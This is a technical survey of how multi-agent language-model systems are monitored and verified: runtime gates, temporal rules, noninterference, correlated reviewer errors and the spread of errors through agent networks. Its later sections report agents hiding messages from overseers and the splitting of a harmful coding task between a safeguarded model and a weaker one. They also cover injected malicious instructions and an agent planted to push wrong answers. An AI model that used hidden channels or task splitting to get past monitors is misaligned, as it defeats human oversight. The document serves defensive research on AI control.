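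The basic human approval check is weak because it passes if one branch has a human step, even if another branch goes straight to a payment. A stricter check removes all the human steps from the graph and tests whether the sensitive tool is still reachable, which would mean that some path avoids human approval.

The program can also check temporal rules by combining the workflow with the rule's automaton. It explores pairs of a workflow step and a monitor state. Suppose a router in the purchasing workflow sends small orders directly from planning to payment. The search starts with the first step and the monitor's first state, follows the small-order branch, and reaches payment with the monitor in the violated state. Testing would have found this violation only if someone had tried a small order. The number of pairs is at most the number of steps times the number of states, so the search is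 fast. Structural checks on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows and 15 temporal policies, all of which they wrote themselves. Five workflows had structural defects, and ten lacked a human approval step. These figures don't measure how common such defects are, because the team included known defects on purpose. Their comparison of the search with ten random traces per workflow is more useful. Both methods found the same violations of two common kinds of rule, but only the search found a missing review of a drafted email, on a path that the random traces had not taken.

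The search follows every path in the graph, including paths a router would never choose in practice, so it can raise false alarms. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The search's guarantee also stops holding if the software changes the workflow during a run, unless the program checks the new graph.

A formal rule can easily miss its purpose. One of the 15 policies, meant to require approval for software deployments, reads "deploy → F approve", which puts the approval after the deployment. The automaton that Xavier and colleagues define for this form reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before an approval, so a run with one deployment and no approval passes. Xavier and colleagues write that none of the policies needed a past-time operator, which their language lacks, but the deployment policy needs one, or some equivalent, if approval is supposed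 to come first. They acknowledge that the same team wrote the policies and designed the language, so policies that did not fit were unlikely to come up.

### Checking events during the run

The simplest runtime monitor watches events and raises an alarm. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) tests one on a demonstration system from Google, in which a weather agent answers questions and passes greetings and farewells to two other agents. The monitor advances one step at every tool call, including transfers of control to another agent. One of its three rules requires that after a transfer to the greeting agent, the next call says hello and the one after returns control to the weather agent.

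When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, ran all three agents, none of the ten runs broke a rule. When a small Llama 3.2 model ran the greeting and farewell agents, three of ten runs did. In the failure shown in the paper, the greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself instead of the weather agent. It then told the user that it had no weather data, although the weather agent did. The monitor detected the error from the order of the calls, without interpreting any text.

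Ten runs per configuration are too few to estimate an error rate, and the models are old. The test script also contained no farewell, so the farewell rule probably passed only because nothing triggered it. An if-then rule passes automatically when its condition never occurs, so an operator who counts passed rules should also count how often each rule's condition occurred.

An alarm raised after a payment may come too late to prevent harm. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call before the agent's software carries it out. The developer writes rules such as "before reading a customer's order, the agent must have identified the customer". Rules can also refer to stored data, for example to require that the order belongs to that customer. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace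 and translates the result into a logical formula. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, then checks whether the call is compatible with the rules. If it isn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model produce another. With open models, Agent-C can discard just part of a call, such as a single argument, but with commercial models it has to request the whole call again.

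Agent-C also has a practical answer to the liveness problem, which is to replace "eventually" with "before the end of the run", so that a violation can be detected from a finite trace. For example, a developer can require that the agent close a file after opening it. Agent-C checks this rule again when the agent tries to finish, and if the file is still open, it marks the run as ending in error.

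Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Compliance with the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The perfect score is largely due to the design, since Agent-C lets through only calls that satisfy the formal rules, so it does not show that the rules cover everything the company wanted. The more informative result is that strict enforcement did not make the agents less useful. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5.

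Agent-C enforces rules on the tool calls of a single agent. To apply the purchasing rule, the software that controls D's payments would also need to know what C had received and sent, and in what order.

Different rules can also require different kinds of monitor. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, passes each monitor only the information it needs and translates the monitors' verdicts into a common form. In the main experiment, a script rather than a language model chose how to respond to computer incidents. A temporal monitor allowed a repair only if an approval had occurred within the last six steps and a backup within the last three. A second monitor checked the destination of outgoing reports and searched them for a secret key. The script made 34 requests, of which six were unsafe. All six went through without monitors, and two went through with either monitor alone. Together, the monitors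 blocked all six and none of the 28 safe requests.

Ferrando also ran the system once in each of four scenarios with a small Llama model choosing the actions. The gate behaved as intended in all four runs, which he calls "single witnesses". They illustrate how enforcement works but cannot show how often a model would choose an unsafe action or how well the system would handle realistic incidents.

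He also proves that such a gate prevents every unsafe effect if four conditions hold: every effect passes through the gate, the software handles requests one at a time, the gate rejects every unsafe request, and a rejection stops the action. The first condition is hard to meet if agents can run their own programs, which may reach the outside world by another route. The second matters when many agents work at once, because two payments could otherwise rely on the same approval before the monitor has recorded either.

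### Counting neighbours

The rules so far name particular agents. In a large network, an operator may instead want a rule such as "no agent pays unless at least two reviewers have approved". Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STL-GO*, provide operators for this. Their logic uses a separate graph for each type of interaction, such as communication or sensing, and extends temporal logic with two ways of counting. "In" counts the edges arriving at an agent from neighbours that satisfy a condition, and "Out" counts the edges leaving it towards such neighbours. In slightly simplified notation, the rule for two reviewers is:

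G(pay → In(R, ≥ 2) approved)

R is a graph with an edge from each reviewer to the agent whose payments it reviews. The formula requires that whenever an agent attempts a payment, at least two of its incoming edges in R come from reviewers that have approved the payment. Changing "≥ 2" to "≤ 100" and counting all incoming messages would instead limit the load on an agent.

The graph R should have at most one edge per pair of agents, because the counting operators count edges. If each message added an edge, one reviewer that sent two approvals would count as two reviewers. The counting operators also apply to a single moment, so if R contained only the messages sent at the time of the payment, an approval from a minute earlier would not count. To include earlier approvals, whoever runs the system can either keep edges in R after their first use or combine the counting operators with temporal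 ones.

An agent can also use the logic to check a rule when it knows the state of only some neighbours. Suppose D has three reviewers. D can conclude that the rule holds if it knows that two have approved, and that the rule fails if it knows that two have not. If it knows of one approval and cannot contact the other two, the answer is "unknown". This differs from the earlier "not yet known" because the missing information is about the present state of other agents, not the future.

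Zhao and colleagues tested the logic on a bicycle-hire network in Jersey City and on simulated drones, not on language models. In the bicycle test, one rule required that when many bicycles arrived at a busy station, no more than four nearby stations should also be filling up quickly. A monitor with all the data found that the rule held on 12 of 31 days. A monitor with data only from nearby stations confirmed the same 12 days but returned "unknown" for the other 19, so it identified none of the violations. Zhao and colleagues assume throughout that every monitor, even the local one, knows the complete graph, which is a strong assumption for agents that can start new agents or communicate through files.

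### Fixed routes or self-organisation

Designers can fix in advance which agents may exchange work, or they can let the agents organise themselves and check the agents' actions at runtime. Researchers disagree about which arrangement is safer.

The best argument for fixed routes is that they forbid everything the designers did not allow, whereas a runtime rule forbids only what somebody thought of. With fixed routes, a program can search every path before the system handles real money, and a person can review a small graph. Fixed routes also make monitoring easier, because any recorded edge outside the intended graph is a reason to investigate. Runtime checks examine only the paths that agents take, and they may stop a job halfway. In one of Ferrando's runs, the gate blocked a report containing a secret after the agent had already carried out the repair.

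One argument for self-organisation is that designers often don't know what a task will require. A programming job may need two worker agents or twenty, depending on what the first one finds. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* argues that a complete description of permitted steps often specifies too much, and that a few temporal rules can cover the critical parts and leave the rest open. Such rules remain valid when the topology changes. Fixed routes can also give false confidence, because they restrict only the channels the designers know about, which may not include one like the purchasing agents' shared file.

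The choice depends mainly on whether the harm has to pass through a few actions that the operator can stop. Harm from payments does, so a company can let its agents organise themselves freely as long as a reliable gate controls every payment. Private data can usually spread in many ways once an agent has read it, so restricting who may communicate with whom protects it better. Many systems contain both kinds of risk and need both fixed routes for sensitive data and gates on irreversible actions. Xavier and colleagues likewise regard checks before and during a run as complementary, but their comparison is only qualitative, and none of these studies ran the same tasks under both arrangements.

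### What the methods need

All these methods need someone to write a rule. The purchasing monitor's rule does not mention A, so the monitor would allow D to pay for a plan that ignored A's findings, as long as C had received and approved it. Kamath and colleagues report that leading language models can translate written policies into formal rules, which saves work, but someone still has to think of the policy. For unforeseen problems, operators can add learned detectors, which look for unusual patterns without a specific rule.

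The methods also need a record of the relevant events. Ferrando tested a rule that an agent may send a report on an incident only after an approval for that incident. When he removed the incident numbers from the monitor's input, the monitor allowed a report on one incident after an approval for another. When he gave it the reporting requests without the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports in the test. Filtering out events can also change the effect of a rule that counts steps. If an approval expires after six events and the monitor stops receiving routine diagnostic events, an old approval will appear more recent than it is.

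Finally, these checks work only if each event is labelled correctly. An automaton may include the event "C sends an approval", but C may write "Fine by me once the supplier confirms the price", which is only a conditional approval. A language model can classify such messages, but the formal verdict is then only as reliable as the classification. In Ferrando's main experiment, the temporal monitor let through a report containing a secret because its input wrongly labelled the report as clean. *Agentproof* has a similar weakness with one toolkit, where it recognises human approval steps by the word "human" in their names.

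The company can avoid much of this ambiguity by having C approve plans through a tool that requires an order number and the version of the plan. Payment software can check these fields without interpreting C's prose. The fields show which plan C approved, but not whether C examined it.

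## Safety properties that cannot be checked one agent or one run at a time

A monitor that has a sensible rule and receives every event can still miss some dangers. Agents that each follow their own rules can together break one the operator cares about. Other requirements concern how often something happens, or what would have happened with different inputs, and a single run cannot show whether they are met.

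### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Suppose a company's support agent can read customer records but cannot publish, while its publicity agent can post on the company's website but cannot open the records. Each agent has its own monitor, which enforces the rule "never publish after reading a customer record". One day the support agent forwards a customer's praise, along with her name and address, to the publicity agent, which posts the whole message as a testimonial. Part of the record is now public, but neither monitor raises an alarm because the support agent published nothing and the publicity agent never opened a record.

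A property is compositional if every system built from components that have the property also has it. The publishing rule is not compositional, so it is a simple example of what Schroeder de Witt and colleagues mean when they claim that security does not compose.

A monitor that reads the combined trace can detect this leak because it receives the read, the message and the post in order. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses a very similar rule, no network writes after a file read, as an example of a property that a single trace can violate. But applied to the whole company, the rule would forbid every post after the first support call, even one about opening hours. The company wants to forbid only posts that reveal something from the records, and the order of events cannot show whether a post does.

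### Noninterference

Noninterference expresses this requirement more precisely. According to SRI's *Computer security theory of noninterference*, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other part later sees. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) explains the original definition by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, which applies to deterministic systems, where the inputs fully determine the outputs. Such a system satisfies noninterference if, for every sequence of inputs, removing all the confidential ones leaves the public outputs unchanged.

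For the support and publicity agents, the customer records are the confidential inputs and the posts are the public outputs. If the publicity agent posts about the refund policy whenever complaints increase, a reader can infer something about the complaints even though the posts contain no customer data. Noninterference forbids this too, which may be stricter than the company wants.

Language models are not deterministic in this sense. For systems whose outputs can vary, Brackin and colleagues prefer a definition by David Sutherland called deducibility security. It requires every possible set of public observations to be consistent with every possible sequence of confidential inputs, so that an outsider can never rule out any of those sequences. But this definition ignores probabilities. If a certain post appears in 99 per cent of runs with a complaint and 1 per cent of runs without one,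 seeing it gives a reader strong evidence of a complaint, even though they can't rule out either possibility.

### Why secure components can leak when connected

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked whether such guarantees still hold when systems are connected. Brackin and colleagues, including McCullough, answer that deducibility security does not, because two systems that each satisfy it can form a system that leaks information.

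For example, suppose agents E and F exchange confidential messages, and E also receives confidential messages from outside. Each agent sends a random number of messages. Both stop at the same moment, and each then publishes whether the total number of confidential messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Considered alone, neither agent reveals anything about what it received, because either result is compatible with any number of incoming messages.

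Once E and F are connected, every message between them adds one to both totals. Suppose E sends F four messages, F sends E two, and E receives three confidential messages from outside. E's total is nine and F's is six, so E publishes "odd" and F publishes "even". Without the outside messages, both totals would have been six. Anyone who reads the two announcements can therefore conclude that E received an odd number of confidential messages from outside.

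The leak depends on E and F sending messages to each other. If F sent its messages elsewhere, F's total would include a random number that E's did not, and comparing the two totals would reveal nothing. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, and gave a method of composition that preserves it when there is feedback.

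A proof that assumed the purchasing agents formed their intended chain, which has no feedback, would therefore not apply once their shared file created a loop.

*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) offers another solution, a property called restrictiveness. When systems with this property are connected, the combined system has it too. But proving that a system has it requires a precise description of what each component can do, which is currently available for ordinary software but not for language models.

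The support and publicity agents leaked without any feedback because the company controlled access to the records but did not label the message between the agents. Brackin and colleagues distinguish access control, which determines who may see information of a given sensitivity, from correct labelling, which determines how sensitive the information is. If the message counts as confidential, the publicity agent violates noninterference by posting it, and if it counts as public, the support agent does so by putting the record in it. If the company had labelled the message, checking one agent would have found the fault. However, labels are hard to maintain when agents summarise and combine what they read. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that a summary or plan can carry sensitive information to an agent that never had access to the original.

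### Hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider describe a general class of requirements, called hyperproperties, that includes noninterference. A trace property is the set of traces it allows. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each of which contains all the traces of one permitted system. If T is the set of all traces a system can produce, the system satisfies the trace property P when T ⊆ P, and the hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. One can check T ⊆ P by examining each trace separately, but checking T ∈ H may require comparing traces with one another.

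For example, a requirement that the average response time in each run be below one second is a trace property, and a run that averages three seconds violates it. If the requirement instead applies to the average over all runs, it is a hyperproperty, and no single trace is enough to check it because faster runs may offset a slow one.

One version of noninterference for systems with random behaviour requires that, if the system can produce traces t₁ and t₂, it can also produce a trace t₃ with the confidential inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. A monitor that has recorded t₁ and t₂ but not t₃ cannot report a violation, because t₃ may still occur in a later run.

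The temporal logic that the monitors of the previous section use refers to one trace at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduces HyperLTL, which adds "for all traces" and "there is a trace". With π and π′ standing for two runs, a strict form of noninterference reads:

∀π ∀π′: G(public inputs of π = public inputs of π′) → G(public outputs of π = public outputs of π′)

Two runs can refute this formula. It is too strict for most language-model agents, whose outputs vary anyway.

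Clarkson and Schneider also show that removing behaviour from a system can break a hyperproperty. Suppose a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit at random. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A narrower version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the original could not do, but it reveals the secret. Trace properties cannot fail this way, because removing traces never adds a bad one. An update that makes an agent's answers less random can therefore preserve all its trace properties and still break noninterference, so an operator has to test for leaks again after the update.

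In practice, such a test is statistical: the operator runs the system many times with each of two secrets and compares how often each public output occurs. Detecting rare leaks takes many runs. If a secret affects the posts in 1 per cent of runs, a test of 100 runs will miss the leak about 37 per cent of the time, and a test of 300 runs will miss it about 5 per cent of the time.

### Three reviewers

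The same difficulty affects a common safety measure, which is to have several agents check each other's work. Suppose the purchasing company replaces C with three reviewers and follows the majority. Each reviewer misjudges 10 per cent of plans. If their errors are independent, the probability that two or three of them are wrong about a given plan is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

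The majority therefore misjudges 2.8 per cent of plans. If the reviewers always err together, it misjudges 10 per cent, and the two extra reviewers do not reduce the error rate.

| Result for one plan | Independent errors | Errors always together |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 90% |
| One wrong | 24.3% | 0% |
| Two wrong | 2.7% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 10% |
| Majority wrong | 2.8% | 10% |

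Suppose all three reviewers approve a plan. Either arrangement could have produced this trace, so the company cannot tell from it which one it has. A split vote would rule out the extreme case in which errors always coincide, but it would not establish independence. Reviewers who share a judgement on 80 per cent of plans and judge the rest independently still split on about 5 per cent of plans, and their majority is wrong on about 8.6 per cent.

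Auditing each reviewer separately, however long, doesn't help either, because every reviewer has a 10 per cent error rate in all these cases. The company needs all three reviewers' results, matched plan by plan, over many plans.

Independent reviewers would be unanimous on 73 per cent of plans, and on ten plans in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. The company can make this comparison without knowing which verdicts were right. To measure the majority's error rate, it also needs plans whose faults it already knows.

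Repeated runs can show that errors coincide but not why. Suppose half the plans are easy and nobody misjudges them, while each reviewer independently misjudges 20 per cent of the hard ones. Every reviewer still has an average error rate of 10 per cent, but the majority is wrong about 5.2 per cent of plans, although the reviewers never influenced one another. To separate the possible causes, the company can intervene:

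- It can change one reviewer's verdict before the others read it, to test whether they copy.
- It can give the reviewers different reference documents, to test whether a shared source misleads them.
- It can replace one reviewer with a different model, to test whether similar training produces the same mistakes.

People who read the verdicts may not notice the problem. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite research in which people treated related pieces of evidence as independent and gave too much weight to repeated information. A manager may therefore trust three approvals more than the reviewers' independence justifies.

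### Measuring coordination across agents

A more general approach is to measure how much a group's behaviour depends on its members jointly. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what they guess. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the sum swings between too high and too low, so the group does better when the agents adopt different roles.

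The method uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources hold about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source alone, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coin tosses and Y is whether they match. Y is independent of each toss on its own, but the two together determine it, so all the information they provide about Y is synergistic.

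Riedl applied three tests. One measures how much synergistic information two agents' present guesses contain about their next guesses, and takes the median over all pairs. Another asks whether the group's present error V predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses X₁ to X₁₀ do in total:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

A positive score indicates synergy. The remaining test measures how much information three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error, and whether they give more than the guesses of the best pair among the three. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. One kind of shuffle broke the link between agents and their identities. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's pattern but broke the alignment between agents.

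Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules of the game, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third also asked agents to consider what others might do. Tests for synergy were positive under all three. But three agents together carried significant information about the group's next error only under the third set, and they carried no more than the best pair did, so the coordination was mostly pairwise alignment. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets.

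These agents did not message one another and affected one another only through the shared feedback, so a graph of direct messages would show ten unconnected nodes. A measure based on behaviour can therefore detect coordination that a message graph misses.

The method is much less suitable for raising an alarm about a particular group. On the test of the group's error, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups were significant at the 5 per cent level, no more than a well-calibrated test would produce by chance. The evidence came from pooling hundreds of groups. Riedl also used a single task and mostly measured coordination between pairs of agents, which can miss coordination that exists only among three or more.

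Strongly coordinated agents can also have a low synergy score. Suppose ten agents copy one another perfectly, and the state of any one of them fully predicts a one-bit group signal. The score S is then 1 − 10 = −9 bits, because the formula subtracts the same information ten times. The information shared by the three reviewers who always err together is also redundant, so an operator who looked only for synergy would miss the dependence that made the extra reviewers useless.

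Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in a follow-up, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about relevant outcomes. They acknowledge that the theory leaves researchers to choose what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, over what period, and how to measure redundancy. Some reasonable requirements for a measure of redundancy contradict one another, so no measure is best for all purposes. The full decomposition becomes infeasible with six or more variables. They recommend repeating the analysis with different choices, as Riedl did with three targets and two measures. They also distinguish detecting synergy from locating it, establishing its cause, controlling it and using it for prediction. Their discussion of agent groups relies on the guessing experiment,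 so it clarifies which conclusions that experiment can support but does not independently confirm its results.

Neither work offers a test for harmful coordination. Agents on the same purchasing team should coordinate, but agents bidding for rival companies should not. The measure can serve as a safety check only after someone decides which agents should act independently.

### Concentrated influence, drift and divided tasks

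Influence can also become concentrated in one agent even if every individual run looks normal. Suppose ten agents propose plans and an orchestrator chooses one. Every run has a winner, so you can't detect concentration from one run. Over 100 runs, each agent might win ten times, or one agent might win 91 times and the others once each. The sum of the squares of the agents' shares of wins is 0.1 in the even case and about 0.83 in the uneven one.

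A high value means that an error in the dominant agent, or an attack on it, would affect most decisions. It doesn't establish a fault, since that agent may just make the best plans. Repeated runs with altered messages measure influence directly, and counting messages is a poor substitute for them.

Shared norms can drift, even without an attacker, when agents treat earlier decisions as precedents. Suppose a reviewer accepts any price up to 2 per cent above the highest price in a shared file of approved plans. If every new plan uses the full allowance, the accepted price doubles after 35 approvals. As with the rewritten news articles, a monitor that compares each approval only with the previous one will miss the change. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues similarly note that attacks that unfold over many sessions can look harmless in any limited period of observation.

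The company can detect the drift if it keeps a fixed reference. "No approved price is more than 20 per cent above the limit set in January" is an ordinary safety property, and a trace covering the whole year can show that it was violated. A monitor that starts afresh with each run can't check this property because it doesn't retain the January limit. For norms that are harder to express as numbers, the company can have the current agents review some plans from January and compare their verdicts with those given at the time.

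A harmful task can also be made of parts that each look harmless. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) that combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards failed. The experimenters gave the capable model the parts that required skill and the weaker model the parts the capable one would refuse. Together, the models produced vulnerable code in 43 per cent of attempts, while either model alone did so in less than 3 per cent. Both models are old, and people designed the division of work, so the figures do not show how often agents would divide a harmful task on their own.

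In principle, one trace is enough to reveal such a task if it contains all the parts and shows what happened to them. A monitor has to judge the purpose of the assembled result, because a rule that checks requests individually would flag few of them. If the models run at different companies, perhaps no one has the whole trace.

### Coordination that looks harmless

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that hidden coordination can be indistinguishable from harmless interaction. If they are right, even a complete record of messages may not be enough to detect it, and adding more detail to the recorded graph would not always help.

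The claim applies only to passive monitors, which read messages without changing them, and only to the worst case, in which agents have both a reason to hide their coordination and the means to do so. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues leave the formal treatment to later work and in places word the claim more cautiously, writing that the available observations "may be insufficient" for reliable detection.

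Motwani and colleagues (2024) provide some experimental evidence that language models can pass hidden information under the watch of equally capable overseers, even without special training. More capable models were better at it. But some forms of hidden communication leave statistical signs that a monitor can find. Agents also don't always hide their coordination. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents used a message board whose contents investigators could later examine. The possibility of hidden communication is a good reason not to treat harmless-looking transcripts as proof of safety, but it is not evidence that reading transcripts is useless in typical cases.

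One response to hidden communication between agents is to have another model paraphrase their messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test with a team of agents that writes computer games. Without paraphrasing, 15 of 50 attempts succeeded, 16 failed, and the rest were partly successful. When a model paraphrased each message without seeing its context, four attempts succeeded and 30 failed. When the model saw the context, three succeeded and 33 failed, and some capacity for hidden communication remained. The test was small and covered only one kind of task, but the drop in successes was large.

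Another response is to look for the effects of hidden messages, which can do harm only if they change what somebody does. An operator can change the information one agent has, rerun the system many times, and compare what the other agents do. This applies noninterference to actions, and it can work even if every message looks harmless. It will fail if the agents act on the hidden information only in circumstances that the test does not reproduce.

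Monitors can use the models' internal activity as well as their text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues mention NARCBench, a benchmark by Rose and colleagues (2026) that accompanies methods for combining signs of deception inside several models into one measure for the group. These methods require access to the models' internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. It is also unclear how well they work against agents that adapt to them.

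The most dependable response may be to limit the harm without trying to detect the coordination. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend constraints on permissions, resources, protocols and shared state. A daily spending limit on D, for example, caps the company's loss whatever the other agents have told D. CaMeL, which they describe, applies a similar idea to data. One model plans the work from the user's request, another reads untrusted data without access to tools, and ordinary software tracks the source of each piece of data and checks it before every tool call. In tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all attempts to insert malicious instructions while completing a similar share of tasks. Extending this protection to networks of agents is still an open problem, and such limits also restrict what honest agents can do.

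### What each property requires

A per-agent monitor reads one agent's transcript, a per-message monitor judges messages one at a time, and a per-graph monitor reads the combined trace of one run. A monitor across runs compares several runs, which may include runs with deliberate changes.

| Property | Observations needed | Monitor that can detect a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No data passes from a confidential source to a public post | Reads, messages and posts in order, with labels for sensitive data | Per graph; per agent if every message has a correct label |
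| Public outputs do not depend on secrets | Outputs from many runs with different secrets | Across runs |
| The average response time over all runs stays below a limit | Response times from all runs | Across runs |
| Reviewers err independently | All reviewers' verdicts on the same plans, over many plans; interventions to find the cause | Across runs |
| Agents that should act independently do not coordinate | Time series of all agents' actions, compared with shuffled data | Across runs; unreliable for a single group |
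| No agent dominates decisions | Outcomes of many runs, with and without changes to each agent's messages | Across runs; a graph can only suggest where to look |
| Shared norms do not drift | Decisions over a long period and a fixed reference | Across runs, or per graph if one trace covers the whole period |
| Agents do not complete a harmful task in harmless-looking parts | The content of all the parts and the assembled result | Per graph, if one monitor receives all the parts |
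| Agents do not coordinate through hidden messages | Actions as well as messages, in runs with changed information; internal activity if available | Sometimes across runs; in the worst case, no passive monitor of messages |

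## Experiments on how errors and attacks spread through agent networks

Most experiments on how errors and attacks spread share a design. The researcher builds a network, usually with fewer than ten agents, and corrupts one agent or one message. The agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, and after each round the researcher measures how many have adopted the false claim or how much accuracy they have lost. The researcher then repeats the tasks with a different topology. If everything else stays the same, a difference in the results comes from either the topology or chance.

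The meaning of a spread count depends on what the researcher plants in the network. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a test in which five agents passed on a random codeword for five rounds, with 20 trials per topology. A codeword is easy to find in a transcript, but agents have no reason to doubt it, so its spread is little evidence of how they treat a claim they could check. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) instead follows factual errors along chains of up to seven agents and records whether each agent corrects, weakens, preserves or amplifies them.

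### A simple model of spread

Suppose an agent sends a false claim to k others, each of which adopts it with probability p. The source then produces pk new cases on average. If every new case sends the claim to k agents that have not heard it, the expected number of new cases after n steps is (pk)ⁿ. With p = 0.3:

| Recipients per agent | pk | New cases at steps 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in a chain | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.09, 0.03, 0.01 |
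| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1 |

Spread dies out when pk is below 1 and grows on average when pk is above 1, though growth is still not certain. With five recipients, there is a 17 per cent chance that none of the first five adopts the claim, and a 32 per cent chance that it eventually dies out.

The model assumes an unlimited number of agents that have not received the claim. But in a complete graph of six agents, the source reaches the other five in the first step, leaving no new agents to reach in the second step.

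The model also assumes that each agent hears the claim only once. If each hearing independently has a 0.3 probability of persuading an agent, ten hearings persuade it with probability 0.97. A chain whose agents keep repeating themselves could then carry a claim through about 34 agents on average, even though k is still 1. Other omissions make the model overestimate spread. An agent may correct a claim after adopting it, or may adopt it too late to pass it on, as B would have done in the purchasing example. The model leaves out the order of messages, which determines the time-respecting paths.

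The assumption that agents decide independently is especially doubtful when they all run on the same model. Suppose every copy accepts the same 30 per cent of false claims. The average p is still 0.3, but any claim that the first agent accepts now passes every other agent in the chain, so the chance that a false claim survives four steps rises from 0.8 per cent to 30 per cent.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* directly tests the calculation with six copies of grok-4.3. In each of 36 invented two-choice tasks, one agent sent a false answer to two, four or five neighbours. The false answer had a reliability score of 0.80, and the neighbours' own evidence had scores between 0.74 and 0.90. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours adopted the false answer, respectively. This is one third of the recipients in every topology, so the results equal pk with p = 1/3,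 where k is the number of neighbours.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters had in effect fixed p in advance. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the displayed scores, adopting the false answer when its own evidence scored 0.74 or 0.78 and never otherwise. In 12 tasks, the experimenters let the false answer spread until it stopped. It reached 20 per cent of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours and 33 per cent when each had four or five. It never took over the network, even with pk above 1, because at most two agents had evidence weak enough to be overruled.

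Cutting links also makes it harder for agents to correct honest mistakes. The same paper gives an example with 32 agents, each right 65 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90 per cent of the time. Under the example's assumptions about exposure, and with an adoption rate of one third, a false claim starts to grow when agents have more than 25 neighbours. Networks with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent therefore meet both requirements. If the adoption rate doubles, no network meets both.

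In this example, extra links are dangerous because they add exposure. If a sender instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, p falls as k rises and pk stays the same. A comparison of topologies is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says whether more links also meant more communication.

### The experiments of 2024

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated chats among up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text. In every round, software paired the agents at random, and a manipulated image could pass from the agent asking a question to the one answering. If c is the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on in a chat and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a round, then:

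dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The formula divides by two because only half the agents ask questions in any round. When β is at most 2γ, the image disappears. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75 per cent for β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1.

In the largest simulation, nearly all the agents were behaving harmfully after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computation, Gu and colleagues started it with 1,024 carriers. By their formula, starting with one carrier would have added about 14 rounds, assuming perfect transmission and no recovery. Each agent kept only its most recent images, so agents recovered by forgetting older ones. In a test with 256 agents, reducing this memory from ten images to two lowered the share of agents behaving harmfully in round 16 from 78 to 54 per cent.

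Random pairing lets any agent meet any other, so this work could not compare topologies. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, did so with six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of which argued for wrong answers. (The first version of *NetSafe* dates from October 2024.) All six answered the same question, then read their neighbours' answers and revised their own, for ten rounds in total. The table gives the average accuracy of the five honest agents in the first and last rounds, in per cent:

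| Topology | Honest agents linked to the attacker | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Cycle | 2 | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Binary tree | 2 | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star | 5 | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

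Yu and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that less connected networks are safer. The complete graph, which has the most links, did better on facts than every topology except the chain, and it did best on mathematics.

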